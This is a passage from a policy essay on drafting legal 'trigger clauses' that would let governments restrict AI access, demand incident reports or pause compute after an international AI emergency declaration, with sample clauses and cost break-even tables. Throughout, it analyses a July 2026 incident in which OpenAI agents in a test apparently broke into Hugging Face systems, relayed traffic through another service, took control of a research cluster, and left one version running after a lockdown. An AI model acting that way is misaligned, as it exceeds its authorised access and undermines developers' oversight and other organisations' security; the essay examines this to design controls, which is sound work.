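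Colgan and colleagues' criticism of current policy is harder to answer. They object that the proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. The same objection applies to a trigger clause, which is also a rule about who decides.

#### Records of where the chips are

An authority cannot address an order to a data centre that it doesn't know about, and some chips are already missing from official figures. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian statistics for 2024–25. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of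 2025. The middle figure, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total.

A register of chip sales, resales and sites would let a regulator list who would receive its orders before an emergency, and let foreign inspectors compare the register with what they find. The November rule is a first step towards one. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and exempts shipments to buyers headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports them monthly. It wouldn't cover chips that had already changed hands. A register shows where chips are but not what they are being used for, so inspectors would still need job records.

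### Restricting access to a model

The order to restrict access would go to the developer, if it runs the model on its own servers, and to any cloud companies that resell it. Within hours they could disable one function, cut off everyone except approved customers, or move users back to an earlier version. They would also need to warn customers who depend on the model. A regulator can check a complete block by signing up as an ordinary customer. Checking a partial block takes more work because someone has to test whether the model refuses the forbidden requests.

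Both companies and governments imposed restrictions in 2026. In April, Anthropic chose to give its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, which were to use it to find and fix software flaws. OpenAI ordered its own lockdown in July, and few outsiders would have noticed because one of the models involved was still in internal testing.

Indonesia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, on 10 January after people used it to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Malaysia blocked it a day later. Malaysia restored access within two weeks and Indonesia after about three, once the company had promised safeguards. A government can therefore block a hosted service within days and lift the block within weeks. But these blocks were blunt, and Grok kept working elsewhere.

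A more selective restriction, like the one Anthropic chose, would be harder for a state to order because someone has to decide who keeps access. Most of the burden falls on customers, and those who most need a powerful model in an emergency may be the ones defending against it, as Hugging Face was when commercial models refused its requests in July. An access order that made no exception for security teams and hospitals could do more harm than the danger it addressed.

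Access is quick to restore. Whether the customers return is another matter, particularly if a competitor's model stayed available.

### Asking for information

Governments have made the most progress on reporting duties. The EU and California already require developers to report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from 1 January 2027.

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline |
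|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, defined broadly as in California | 72 hours |

The code of practice is a 2025 document that companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. It gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, its shortest deadline, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. One of the proposals in Congress described by Rep. Lieu's office would give companies seven days to report incidents to the department, which would then have 48 hours to inform Congress of the worst ones.

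What a reporting duty covers depends more on its definitions than on its deadlines. California's definition of a reportable incident includes four kinds of event, and three of them require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, except during a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI could have argued that the Hugging Face break-in met none of them, because nobody was hurt and it began in a test. This is presumably why Newsom wanted the agency to consider adding loss of control.

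Under all of these laws, the company decides whether a reportable incident has happened, and the reporting deadline runs from that decision. An emergency duty could instead begin with a question from the authority, which the company would have to answer even if the answer was no. If a regulator had ordered developers on 16 July to search their logs within 24 hours, OpenAI might have found the connection up to three days sooner. Credible denials from four or five competitors would also have narrowed the search.

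An emergency reporting duty could also cover companies that existing laws leave out, such as cloud providers and the victims of an attack. It could require a list of all current training runs above a certain size, which a regulator would need before ordering a pause. In the EU, where the Commission can already demand documents from model providers, the duty would mainly add a deadline measured in hours and cover more companies.

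The authority can check the answers when two companies hold records of the same event, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did in July. Otherwise it has to rely on penalties for lying and on whistleblowers.

The reporting duty takes up some of companies' staff time and creates a risk of leaks. It is easy to lift, but lifting it doesn't undo the disclosure of trade secrets to the government, so the law should specify who may see the answers and for what purpose. It should also allow the authority to share them with the body that made the declaration. Otherwise, each government will hold only part of the evidence and the international body will have none.

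### The British government's objection

Alex Sobel's proposal would have let British ministers "direct the shutdown" of data centres, or of AI systems that data centres use, in an AI emergency, according to ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*. The Cabinet Office rejected the idea, saying that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" and that a block in Britain would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing the same models. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes both remarks from the BBC. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is far more worried about AI than the Cabinet Office appears to be, agreed that switching off access would do little to protect anyone if American companies went on to build superintelligence.

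The objection is correct about the dangers that worry people most. If criminals abroad use an American model to attack a British hospital, blocking the model in Britain does not protect the hospital. An order to a data centre in Slough will not stop a model that escapes from a laboratory in California.

The case for relying on an international declaration is much weaker when the danger comes from use inside Britain. If a model that British hospitals or power companies rely on starts to malfunction, ministers can see the failures themselves and protect those services by making them stop using it, whatever happens in other countries. They don't need an international body to declare an emergency first. Tim Clement-Jones, whose version of the amendment also failed, had this sort of case in mind when he called the power a "vital safety net" for critical national infrastructure, according to ITPro's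 *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*.

So the objection is strongest for dangers that cross borders, which are the ones an international trigger is meant for. It concerns one country acting alone, and how much it proves depends on which other countries also act.

### Who has the compute

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, including chips made there, and about 18% elsewhere. The estimate is based on customs records and data on domestic chip production. The table shows what a pause would cover if each state halted all the AI compute on its territory.

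| States that pause | Share of AI compute covered |
|---|---|
| United States and China | 82% |
| United States alone | 72% |
| Every state except the United States | 28% |
| Every state except the United States and China | 18% |
| China alone | 10% |

The estimates differ somewhat. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's chart that cites Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, gives the United States 75%, China 15%, the EU less than 5% and all other countries 5%. Epoch AI's May 2025 count, which covered only GPU clusters, also found about three-quarters in the United States and 15% in China. Britain has less than 5% by all these measures. The American share is growing, and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's figures.

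The 20 countries whose leaders signed the September appeal, together with the rest of the EU, therefore hold at most 18% of the world's AI compute, and probably much less. Even if all of them passed identical trigger clauses, more than four-fifths of the world's AI compute would be unaffected.

Even if a 30-day pause covered the 82% of computing power attributed to the United States and China, the remaining 18% could in theory train several frontier models in that time. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the world had 17.1 million H100 equivalents. One per cent of that, or 171,000 chips, could do $100 million worth of training, the threshold in the Kill Switch Act, in about 12 days.

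In practice it would be much harder. The remaining chips are scattered among many owners, most are busy, and a large training run needs many of them connected together. Even the big sites outside the United States are still relatively small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Time and money could close the gap, though, so a long pause would be easier to undermine than a short one.

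A law's reach also depends on whether it covers chips by where they are or by who controls them. Chinese companies rent compute abroad, largely in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk estimated in April that this made up more than a third of China's total compute, and in November, using a new model, a fifth. A Chinese law addressed to data centres in China would miss those chips, while one addressed to Chinese companies would reach them. Malaysia or Thailand could also reach the chips on its own territory. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, two former White House officials discuss how the new American rule could push Chinese customers from Johor in Malaysia to rented chips in northern Virginia, because it doesn't cover data centres inside the United States. A pause that bound only data centres or only companies would encourage similar moves.

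### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models limit all three measures because a government cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. It can order hosting platforms to remove a model's files and cloud companies to stop running it, and it can forbid businesses to use it. But the developer cannot shut off downloaded copies, and people with suitable hardware of their own can keep running them. The developer also cannot see what users do with those copies, which limits what a reporting duty can reveal.

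How serious this is depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and soon published its weights. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a market commentary and a weak source, reports that a joint American and British assessment found the model well below the latest American models in cyber capabilities. It also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that American models are about six and a half months ahead of Chinese ones overall.

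If that is roughly right, restricting a dangerous closed model gives people a few months before something similar is free to download. Those months are useful if developers and security teams spend them repairing the software that the model can break into, but they help little if nobody can fix the danger in that time. A declaration about a closed model would also need to come before a competitor published an equivalent, because after that an access restriction mostly disadvantages people who obey the law.

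Running a very large open model still takes expensive hardware, which many users rent, so orders to cloud companies would reach a fair number of users, but probably not the determined ones.

### What a shared trigger would need from Washington and Beijing

The reply to the Cabinet Office is that a shared trigger is meant to make states act together. If Britain, the United States and China all had laws triggered by the same declaration, Britain would not be acting alone when it blocked a model. I think this reply is good in principle but has no practical force at present, because the United States and China have no such laws.

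Once the United States and China had paused, companies could still move their work to the 18% of compute in other countries, so clauses in smaller states such as Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates or Britain would matter a great deal. Before that they matter very little, and a British clause could wait until other states' laws were in place.

The United States would need a law that covers training, unreleased models and the owners of data centres, none of which the Kill Switch Act properly covers. It would also have to accept a declaration it could not simply overrule. The government could start by pausing alone. If the US lead really is about six months, a 30-day pause would use up only a small part of it. Three or four renewals would use up most of it, and developers would raise that objection on the first day.

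China's government could make its companies pause without a new law, but it would have to prove to other states that they had. Those states would want a published order and a way to check compliance, such as inspectors or electricity data. They would also want a list of China's chips, which would be difficult for Beijing because a complete list would include hundreds of thousands that smugglers appear to have brought in against American export rules. Washington would probably have to promise not to use the list to punish the suppliers, which would be hard for an administration that has just tightened those rules.

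Each side also has a reason to think that an equal pause favours the other. For Beijing, it would preserve an American advantage in compute of about seven to one. American officials could answer that Chinese researchers would spend the month improving their methods, which takes fewer chips, and narrow the gap. A short pause would ease both worries, and so would a declaration that names a specific danger, because the two governments could then argue about the danger instead of the race.

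The politics in late 2026 are not encouraging. Miller points out in *The chip war's next battleground* that the Shenzhen summit ended without extending the trade truce, which expires in January. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce even its own November rule. A government that hesitates to enforce limits on a rival's companies would find it even harder to shut down its own companies' computing.

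## Drafting the trigger: what is automatic, for how long, and how it ends

A legislature writing a trigger clause has to decide how much should happen before any domestic approval. The table lists the options from strongest effect to weakest, and the hours and days are only examples.

| Option | When the body declares an emergency | What the government can do | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
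| Full automatic effect | The measure applies until the body ends the emergency | Ask the body to end it, or ask parliament to repeal the clause | UN asset freezes in Britain today |
| Automatic effect for a fixed time | The measure applies at once and lapses after seven days | Extend it or let it lapse | Britain's temporary UN freezes under the 2017 Act |
| Effect unless the government objects | The measure applies after 48 hours | Object in time | The oil treaty's Governing Board, which must vote to stop the emergency measures |
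| Effect after domestic confirmation | Nothing happens until a minister confirms | Refuse or stay silent | The WHO routes in Swiss and German health law |
| Duty to decide and give reasons | Nothing happens, but the minister must answer within 48 hours | Refuse and publish the reasons | None among the laws described above |

If a measure takes effect fully automatically, nothing delays it after the declaration, but the state cannot quickly end it. That is tolerable when the measure freezes one person's bank account but much harder to defend when it stops an industry.

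An automatic measure that lapses after a week still takes effect quickly, but does less damage if it was triggered by mistake. The government doesn't have to act to end a false alarm, and if the alarm seems real, it has that week to look at the evidence.

Giving the government 48 hours to object mainly changes who has to take responsibility for a pause, though it looks like a compromise between automatic effect and confirmation. A minister who lets the deadline pass has in effect ordered a pause without signing anything, which some ministers would prefer. A pause would also take effect if a coalition government could not agree.

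A duty to decide is legally the weakest option because the minister may refuse for any reason he or she is willing to publish. In practice it might achieve more than a confirmation clause with no deadline, since the Swiss government took 29 days to act on Covid-19 and could legally have taken longer.

### What happens if the minister says nothing

Two American bills set opposite defaults for when the government misses a deadline. The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make developers give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before releasing them. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate a model and could take 30 more, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company's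 request for the homeland security secretary to reconsider an order fails if the secretary doesn't reply within five days.

A trigger clause also needs a default for when the minister makes no decision, and the right default depends on the measure. A reporting duty can safely continue without a decision. An industry-wide pause probably should not apply without one, but then the clause needs some way to force a decision, or a minister who finds the choice embarrassing will not make it.

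The question the minister has to answer should also be one officials can settle in two days. Three members of the House outlined a SAFE AI Act on 19 November that would allow the government to stop models posing a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI objects that this standard depends on judgement and that the outline does not specify what evidence would meet it. A better test would be whether the dangerous model is running in the country, whether anyone there can use it, and whether its effects could arrive from abroad.

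### Two sample clauses

The first sample uses automatic effect for a fixed time and covers only reporting:

*(1) When [the named body] publishes a declaration that an AI emergency exists, every covered company must answer the questions in the Schedule within 24 hours, and any further question from the Authority about the declared danger within 24 hours of receiving it.*

*(2) This duty ends seven days after publication unless the Minister extends it, once, by up to 23 days.*

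*(3) A company does not breach this section while it neither knows nor has reasonable cause to suspect that the declaration exists.*

The second sample uses a duty to decide and covers a compute pause:

*(1) Within 48 hours after [the named body] publishes or widens a declaration that an AI emergency exists, the Minister must either (a) order covered operators to halt training and internal testing of the models that the declaration names or describes, for up to 30 days, or (b) publish a decision not to do so.*

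*(2) In either case the Minister must publish reasons, which must address whether the danger could reach [the country] and whether a milder measure would be enough.*

*(3) If the Minister does neither, a court may order a decision within 24 hours at the request of any member of Parliament.*

The reporting clause needs a list of questions in its schedule because a regulator would lose the first day writing them after the declaration. The pause clause mentions internal testing because the Hugging Face attack came out of a test of finished models, and a pause on training alone would not have covered that test. The pause clause also restarts the clock when the body widens its declaration, so that an earlier refusal, even a sensible one, does not settle the matter under the wider declaration.

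### Which measures should start by themselves

The argument for having emergency powers take effect automatically is that it saves days. Acting days earlier helps if the emergency is real and does harm if the alarm is false, so drafters can work out how likely a real emergency must be for automatic effect to do more good than harm.

Suppose a government needs D days to confirm a declaration. Let p be the chance that the event needs the measure, and let C be the loss the measure causes per day. Let B be the loss the country avoids by acting D days sooner, minus the loss the measure causes in that time.

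If the alarm is real, automatic effect gains B. If it is false, the country pays C for D days and gets nothing for it. Automatic effect therefore pays if

p × B > (1 − p) × C × D,

which is the same as

p > CD / (B + CD).

The table applies this to three measures with a delay of seven days. All the amounts are invented.

| Measure | Cost per day (C) | Loss averted (B) | Automatic effect pays if p is above |
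|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | $0.1 million | $20 million | 3% |
| Access restriction | $20 million | $500 million | 22% |
| Compute pause | $500 million | $5 billion | 41% |

A week of pausing costs $3.5 billion, and 3.5 divided by 8.5 is about 0.41. A week of reporting costs $0.7 million, so a legislature could make the reporting duty automatic even if it expected most declarations to be false alarms.

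The WHO's record gives a very rough estimate of p. Since the Swiss Epidemics Act took effect, the WHO has declared six new emergencies, and Switzerland appears to have activated its special situation only for Covid-19. If one declaration in six needs emergency measures in a given country, p is about 17%, which is high enough for an automatic reporting duty but far too low for an automatic pause. Six cases from another field are thin evidence, and an AI body might be more or less cautious than the WHO.

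#### How the answer moves

Only the ratio between CD and B matters, so changing either by the same factor has the same effect. For the compute pause:

| Assumption changed | Break-even p |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| Loss averted is $50 billion | 7% |
| Pause covers few runs and costs $50 million a day | 7% |
| Loss averted is $500 million | 88% |
| All American AI compute stops, at about $1.4 billion a day | 66% |

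The $1.4 billion comes from the earlier $43 billion estimate for idling all American compute for 30 days. The results range from 7% to 88%, so the formula can show which disagreements matter but cannot settle whether a pause should be automatic.

The most important one is about B, which is only the loss that the extra seven days avert. Somebody who thinks a runaway model could kill everyone will be tempted to enter an enormous number, and at $1 trillion the break-even falls to about 0.3%. But if the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and there is a one in 200 chance that those seven days decide whether it happens, B is back at $5 billion. So a person can take the danger very seriously and still oppose an automatic pause if they think the government would confirm it in time anyway.

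Shortening the confirmation delay from seven days to two leaves the break-even at 41% if the loss builds up evenly. The wasted cost of a false alarm falls to $1 billion, but acting two days sooner averts less loss than acting seven days sooner, and the two effects cancel out.

The break-even threshold for an automatic pause changes when the harm comes early. Suppose an escaped agent does $4 billion of its $5 billion of damage in the first two days. An automatic pause is then worthwhile above 20% for those two days alone, but only above 71% for the remaining five. That is a good argument for a very short automatic period.

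How much of the industry a measure covers matters at least as much as the type of measure. Halting one named model that has no customers yet might cost its developer $5 million a day (also invented). If halting it a week sooner could avert $500 million in losses, an automatic halt would be worth its cost when the chance of averting them exceeded about 7%. A legislature could therefore make a halt automatic when the declaration names a particular model, and still require the minister's decision for anything that covers the whole industry.

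The formula leaves out at least one cost. After a false alarm, governments and companies take the next declaration less seriously. If that loss of trust costs $1 billion, the break-even for the pause rises from 41% to 47%.

#### Why the declaring body would wait

The declaring body can make the same calculation. If its declaration automatically starts a pause, and it takes the cost into account, it will wait until it thinks the chance of a real emergency is above 41%, but it can declare an emergency at 3% if the declaration starts only a reporting duty.

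When one declaration triggers both measures, the break-even for the package is again about 41%, because the cost of reporting is negligible compared with the cost of pausing. Regulators could then ask urgent questions only when the body was nearly ready to pause the industry, but they need the answers much earlier.

The WHO's experience suggests this worry is realistic. Fear of economic harm made officials reluctant to declare an emergency over Ebola in 2014, and vaccine contracts gave the phase 6 decision financial consequences in 2009.

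Waiting for better evidence can also use up the time the clause is supposed to save. If a clause saves seven days after the declaration but makes the body declare eight days later than it otherwise would, the emergency powers take effect a day later than they would have without the clause.

Two grades of declaration would reduce the problem. The lower grade would start reporting, and only the higher grade would oblige the minister to decide about a pause. The pandemic emergency level in the amended health regulations is a precedent for this.

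### Waiting for the states that have the compute

The daily cost C does not include what a state loses by falling behind its rivals when it pauses alone. A legislature can limit that loss with a reciprocity clause, under which the pause starts only when enough other states have acted.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, on greenhouse gases, is a useful model. No government wanted to cut emissions while its competitors did nothing. The treaty therefore bound nobody until 55 states had ratified it, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. A government could ratify early without being bound until enough others had joined. The treaty took effect for all of them on 16 February 2005.

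An AI clause could work the same way. After a declaration, each government issues its pause order, and all the orders take effect 24 hours after the states that have issued them together hold a given share of the world's AI compute. An order must count towards that share before it takes effect, because otherwise every state would wait for the others and no pause would begin.

The share is hard to choose. If the United States has 72% of the compute and China 10%, no threshold above 28% can be met without the United States. But a threshold of 80% or 85% could be met without China, because the United States and the rest of the world have 90% between them. Only a threshold above 90% would require China to take part, and it would also require about half of the compute outside the United States and China.

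A simpler rule would require 80% and name the United States and China as necessary members, since those two could reach 80% between them. But any named state could then block the trigger by refusing to join. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 listed states, some of which have refused, and it is still not in force thirty years later.

A percentage threshold can also give one country a veto without naming it. After the United States, with 36% of the relevant emissions, declined to join the Kyoto Protocol, the others could not reach the required 55% without Russia's 17%. Russia ratified in November 2004, months after the EU had agreed terms for its entry into the World Trade Organization. The treaty took more than seven years to come into force.

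Kyoto's negotiators avoided one dispute by using emissions from a past year as the baseline, which nobody could change. AI compute grows too fast for a past year's figures to work, and estimates of China's share already differ. The law could list each state's share in a schedule, which the regulator would update every year from published data. States would probably then argue about the numbers before an emergency, which is much better than doing so during one.

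The clause also needs a rule for what happens if a large state lifts its pause early. The obvious rule is that the other orders lapse after, say, 72 hours if the share falls below the threshold. This would let any state needed to meet the threshold end the pause for everyone, but the others would be unlikely to keep pausing anyway while most of the world's chips were running.

None of this should apply to a reporting duty. A regulator in one country gets useful answers whether or not anybody else is asking.

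### How the measures end

Britain has fairly strict rules for ending emergency measures. Under Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, emergency regulations last at most 30 days. Ministers must put them before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and they lapse seven days after that unless both Houses approve them. The two Houses can also end them at any time by resolution.

The 30-day limit is weak because ministers may make new regulations when the old ones lapse, so a dozen renewals can extend the powers to a year. Critics raised this when a committee examined the bill, as TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 25* (2003) records. They accepted the seven-day vote but pointed out that a government with a majority can expect to win such votes. They wanted any extension beyond the first period to need a full Act of Parliament, and cited the anti-terrorism Act that followed the attacks of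 11 September 2001 as an example.

That demand is realistic for an AI pause. Parliament passed the 2001 Act about a month after the government introduced it, so a 30-day pause would leave roughly enough time for an emergency bill. A legislature that finds this too strict could allow one extension by simple vote and require a statute after 60 days.

#### Brazil's three end dates

A law can also end with an event instead of a date. Brazil tried both in the same law.

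President Jair Bolsonaro signed Brazil's Covid-19 law, the *Lei nº 13.979, de 6 de fevereiro de 2020* (2020), seven days after the WHO declared the emergency. It allowed quarantine, compulsory tests and vaccination, and the requisition of private goods. Article 1 required the health minister to set the length of the national emergency, which could not exceed the period declared by the WHO. Under Article 8, the law itself stayed in force for as long as the international emergency lasted.

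The cap protected Brazilians against a government that wanted to keep its powers after the danger had passed, but it gave them little protection in a long emergency. The Covid-19 PHEIC lasted 1,191 days, until 5 May 2023, and the original text did not require Brazil's Congress to vote again during that time.

In August 2020 Congress changed Article 8 so that the law would expire with a legislative decree that recognised a state of public calamity for purely fiscal purposes. That decree ended on 31 December 2020. The opposition party Rede Sustentabilidade told the Supreme Court that Congress had made the change for technical budget reasons. As the year ended, Brazil was about to lose its main health powers, with cases rising and three bills to extend the decree still pending.

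On 30 December Justice Ricardo Lewandowski (2020), in *Medida Cautelar na Ação Direta de Inconstitucionalidade 6.625 Distrito Federal*, interpreted Article 8 so that the articles on quarantine, testing, vaccination and similar health measures stayed in force while the rest of the law expired. Brazil had by then counted 7.5 million infections and 191,600 deaths. Lewandowski said he could not rule out that lawmakers had meant the measures to last until the most critical phase was over, since nobody could have foreseen how long the disease would persist.

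The judge had good practical reasons, but he set no new end date. The party had asked for the measures to last until the end of 2021 or the end of the WHO's emergency, whichever came later. Congresso em Foco reported that they would last until the Brazilian government or the WHO ended them. In April 2022 the health minister declared the national emergency over. Two months later Lewandowski (2022), in *Voto*, insisted that the minister's order could not change the full court's decision, which had preserved the measures for as long as the pandemic lasted. The WHO ended its emergency more than a year after the minister's order.

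So a Brazilian official could have argued for an end in December 2020, April 2022 or May 2023. Lewandowski's ruling quotes a legal scholar, Tercio Sampaio Ferraz Junior, who explains that a law ending on a set date leaves nothing to discuss, but if it ends when a calamity is over, somebody has to argue about whether it is over.

An AI law could avoid most of this by ending a measure on whichever of these comes first:

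- the expiry date, unless parliament has voted to renew;
- the day the international body ends its declaration;
- the day the minister or parliament ends the measure at home.

Brazil's experience also suggests that the expiry date should not depend on a law made for another purpose. If a measure expires while parliament is away, it should continue for a few days so that parliament can return and vote. Otherwise judges will face the same choice as Lewandowski, between letting the powers lapse when they are most needed and rewriting the statute.

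The law must also specify what remains in effect after the emergency powers lapse. Britain's Act provides that a lapse doesn't affect anything already done under the regulations, and Brazil's law let emergency contracts run to their own end dates. After an AI emergency, companies should still face penalties for breaches committed during it, and officials should still have to protect the trade secrets they received.

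#### Court review

With a 30-day limit, most orders would end before a judge had ruled on them. The AI Kill Switch Act, a U.S. House bill, would allow 60 days to challenge an order in the D.C. Circuit, twice the length of a 30-day pause, and would set no deadline for the court's decision.

A better clause would let a court hear an urgent application within 72 hours and suspend the order for one company without lifting it for the others. The court could check whether the declaration exists, whether the order covers the company and whether a milder measure would be enough. It could rarely judge in that time whether the international body was right about the danger, so judges should also be able to rule after the order has lapsed. Otherwise a government could avoid ever defending an order by issuing a series of short ones.

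The same bill has a grace period that could undermine a short pause if one were added. A company does not violate the bill if a technical defect caused the breach and the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. That is reasonable for a permanent duty to maintain an off switch, but during a 30-day pause, a developer could blame a defect for leaving a training run going, fix it on the last day, and not have violated the bill.

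#### Compensation

The Kill Switch Act provides no compensation. Brazil's law promised fair payment afterwards to owners whose goods or services the authorities requisitioned, but it made no such promise to businesses that lost money because of quarantine. A compute pause is more like a quarantine, because the government shuts down the chips rather than using them.

There is still a case for some compensation, because companies that expect to bear the whole cost have a strong reason to fight the declaration and to hide evidence that could lead to one. At the rental price assumed earlier, paying for seven idle days would cost about $34 million for 100,000 H100s and about $10 billion for all American compute, so the pause should probably be narrow, whoever pays.

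The main objection to compensation is that a finance ministry that has to pay it will press the minister to refuse. Compensation moves the cost of a pause from companies to taxpayers, so the break-even point for the country as a whole stays the same, but the pause costs more for the government that has to decide on it.

The government could pay companies a fixed rate for idle hardware whether or not the emergency turns out to have been real, excluding the company whose model caused it. If it paid only after false alarms, it would have a reason to insist that every alarm had been real. Lost profits from a delayed model are too speculative to compensate.

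### The July 2026 incident under the two sample clauses

Suppose the United States had had both sample clauses in July 2026, and a competent body had declared a lower-grade emergency on the day Hugging Face disclosed the attack, then widened it on the day OpenAI admitted its role. For simplicity, both grades of emergency start the 48-hour clock for deciding on a pause. The table shows what each clause would have required.

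| Date | What actually happened | Reporting clause (automatic, seven days) | Pause clause (duty to decide in 48 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | Duty starts; questions go to Hugging Face and all large developers | Clock starts |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer | First answers due | |
| 18 July | Attacker still unknown | Authority compares the answers | Decision due; probably a refusal with reasons |
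| 19 July | Alert at OpenAI; agents control a research cluster | Authority can ask OpenAI about it, if it suspects OpenAI | |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the connection | OpenAI must correct its earlier answer if the Authority asks again | |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits its role | Authority questions OpenAI about every copy of the models | Body widens its declaration; clock restarts |
| 23 July | OpenAI locks down the main model's weights | Duty ends unless the minister extends it | Second decision due; probably a halt for the named models |
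| 25 July | OpenAI has stopped the main model | Extended duty continues | Inspectors check the halt |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds another version still running | OpenAI must answer questions about it | OpenAI has breached the order |
| 15 August | | Extended duty ends | |
| 22 August | | | Order expires unless Congress renews it |

Neither clause could have prevented the break-in, which ended three days before the declaration. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, put the gap between the intrusion and OpenAI's confirmation to Hugging Face at roughly ten days. The reporting clause could have shortened only the part of that gap after 16 July, by three days at most.

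Even that gain is uncertain. A legal question would have made OpenAI look for its own part in the attack as well as damage to its own data. But OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had used an account on another service as a relay, so a search for direct traffic to Hugging Face might have missed some of their activity. Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 attack events, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The authority should therefore have collected Hugging Face's technical traces first and sent them to every developer with its questions.

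The seven-day period would have been long enough, though not by much. OpenAI found the connection on the fourth day after the declaration and made it public on the fifth. A three-day duty would have lapsed on 19 July, the day before OpenAI found the connection.

On 18 July the minister would have known little more than on the day of the disclosure, so refusing a pause would have been reasonable.

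An automatic pause from 16 July might have stopped the agents sooner if it had covered internal tests. It would also have cost $3.5 billion in a week, on the invented figures. Hugging Face found that the attackers had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. If stopping the test a few days earlier had been worth $100 million, an automatic pause would have been worthwhile only if the emergency was more than 97% likely to be real. The value would be higher for anyone who thinks that agents with control of a research cluster could have done far worse.

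The second decision, on 23 July, looks easier because the source was known and the halt could be narrow. Its main benefit would have been inspection, because an inspector with access to job records might have found the version that OpenAI overlooked until 29 July.

The order would have expired on 22 August, four days before the outside investigators published anything. Congress would have had to vote on renewal in August, when its members are usually away from Washington, knowing mostly what OpenAI had told it. The clause should therefore require an interim report from independent investigators about a week before any renewal vote.
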